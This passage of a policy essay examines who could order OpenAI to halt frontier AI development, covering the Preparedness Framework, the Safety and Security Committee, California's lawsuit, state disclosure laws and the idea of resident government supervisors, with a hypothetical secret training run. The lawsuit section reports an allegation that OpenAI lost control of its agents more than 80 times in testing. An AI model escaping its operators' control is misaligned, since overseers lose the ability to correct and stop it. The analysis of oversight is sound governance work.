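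OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous abilities, already provided for stopping further development once a model reaches the critical level. OpenAI had also said that it would update the framework before any model got that far. Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for classing Astra as critical in hacking without having updated the framework, and after restarting its largest run. OpenAI had listed new protections for Astra, including isolated testing, restricted network access and more monitoring. These may have been good protections, but OpenAI wanted to resume and also decided for itself that they were good enough.

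The pauses suggest that stopping a large run is not technically difficult and that a developer can do it while still serving customers. They are much weaker evidence that monitors could maintain a halt, because nobody was trying to keep OpenAI stopped after it wanted to restart.

### Who can order OpenAI to stop

None of the published terms gives an embedded evaluator the power to stop work. If Transluce can't resolve a dispute over access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI, it can go to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise a concern with the committee directly.

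The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can stop it from releasing a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a trial that it had formally requested two delays and that the company had not resisted. Its questions had also delayed other models. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure as a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose, in return for 20 concessions. One was that OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, in safety and security decisions.

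It is less clear that the committee could enforce a halt on training. OpenAI has not published how it defines the safety and security decisions that need the committee's approval, so outsiders don't know whether starting a new training run is one of them. The members work part-time. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had any dedicated staff, and everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Such a committee could reasonably review a release over several weeks, but it would struggle to respond to an alert overnight, and in ten hours Larkfield's run from the earlier example would complete about 4 × 10²³ operations.

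The attorneys general could ask a court to enforce the restructuring agreements, and they can issue subpoenas and sue under their states' other laws, but none of these powers puts a state official inside OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding information about the Hugging Face breach.

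### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, the same day OpenAI announced its evaluators, California sued the company and its foundation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that it tested models without proper oversight, knowing they were dangerous. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court had ruled on these allegations when the press reported the case.

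OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the attorney general's office.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* gives the fullest list of the remedies California seeks: injunctions, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The complaint's title also lists abatement, which means ending the alleged public nuisance. Neither the title nor the press accounts mention a monitor.

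A judge could still appoint one, because "other equitable relief" is a broad phrase. California's Unfair Competition Law, the basis of the first claim, expressly allows a court to appoint a receiver where necessary to prevent unfair competition. So the case could in theory lead to either of the arrangements that Larkfield's judge is considering. A receiver seems very unlikely unless OpenAI loses and then defies an injunction, given how long the judge in the Rikers case tried other remedies first.

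The wording of any injunction would matter more at first. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the attorney general said he wants the court to make OpenAI obey the law and test and develop its models safely. An order to develop models safely would be very hard to enforce through contempt of court, because engineers disagree about what is safe. It would be far easier to check compliance with an order not to run hacking evaluations on any machine with a route to the internet.

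The penalty could be trivial or enormous, depending on what the court counts. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

If the court instead counted each customer who relied on a misleading statement, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. Only the larger figure comes close to deterring Larkfield from a secret run worth $20 billion.

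Scripps News also links to a report that advocacy groups have sued AI companies to freeze their models. California is not known to have asked for anything that close to a halt.

### State laws and government supervisors

California and New York already regulate the largest AI developers, mainly by requiring disclosure. California's law, SB 53, makes them publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Larkfield could finish 15% of its 100-day run in 15 days, and a secret run might not count as an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. By the deterrence formula, that fine would stop a company from seeking $20 billion only if the company put its chance of being caught by the state above 99.99%.

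New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives AI developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office to oversee them inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks in the state. The office can learn from the department's experienced bank examiners, although the law doesn't station any of them at an AI company.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that neither state makes developers hire an independent evaluator, and proposes that each developer have at least one. The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's own tests and risk reports. Some members of Congress have proposed a bill that would require independent security audits for the most powerful models. Both measures would help expose weak safeguards, but an annual audit would not replace monitoring the chips.

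Amodei has also proposed that a government agency could block or withdraw any model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the plan, under which qualified third parties would first test models for four dangers, including loss of control and automated AI research. Like the release certificate suggested earlier, the plan would not cover models that Larkfield used only internally, unless the agency could also enter the building and stop a run.

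In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Wills made a general case for oversight closer to bank examination. A supervisor is an official who can obtain a company's private information and has discretion over how to respond. That discretion is useful in AI because the rules may be out of date within months. An inspector who discovered a new way to train models on a few chips could start watching for it the same day, without waiting for new legislation.

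Discretion is also the best reason to doubt the idea, since Silicon Valley Bank's examiners used theirs to postpone decisions. A resident AI inspector would have even less experience to rely on than those examiners had. The risk of capture could also be greater, because the inspector would probably earn far less than the company's engineers.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a few organisations. If the same three or four groups evaluate every developer, they may all miss the same thing, and one group's dispute with a company could leave a large gap in oversight. Governments could reduce these risks by training their own inspectors and rotating them, though that would take years.

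Government supervision could also endanger a halt, because officials stationed at Larkfield would learn where the weights are, which engineers matter most and how to restart the cluster. If the government later wanted the model for itself, it would already know how to get it. A legislature could limit this danger by placing the officials under an independent agency and forbidding them to pass technical details to the military or intelligence services.
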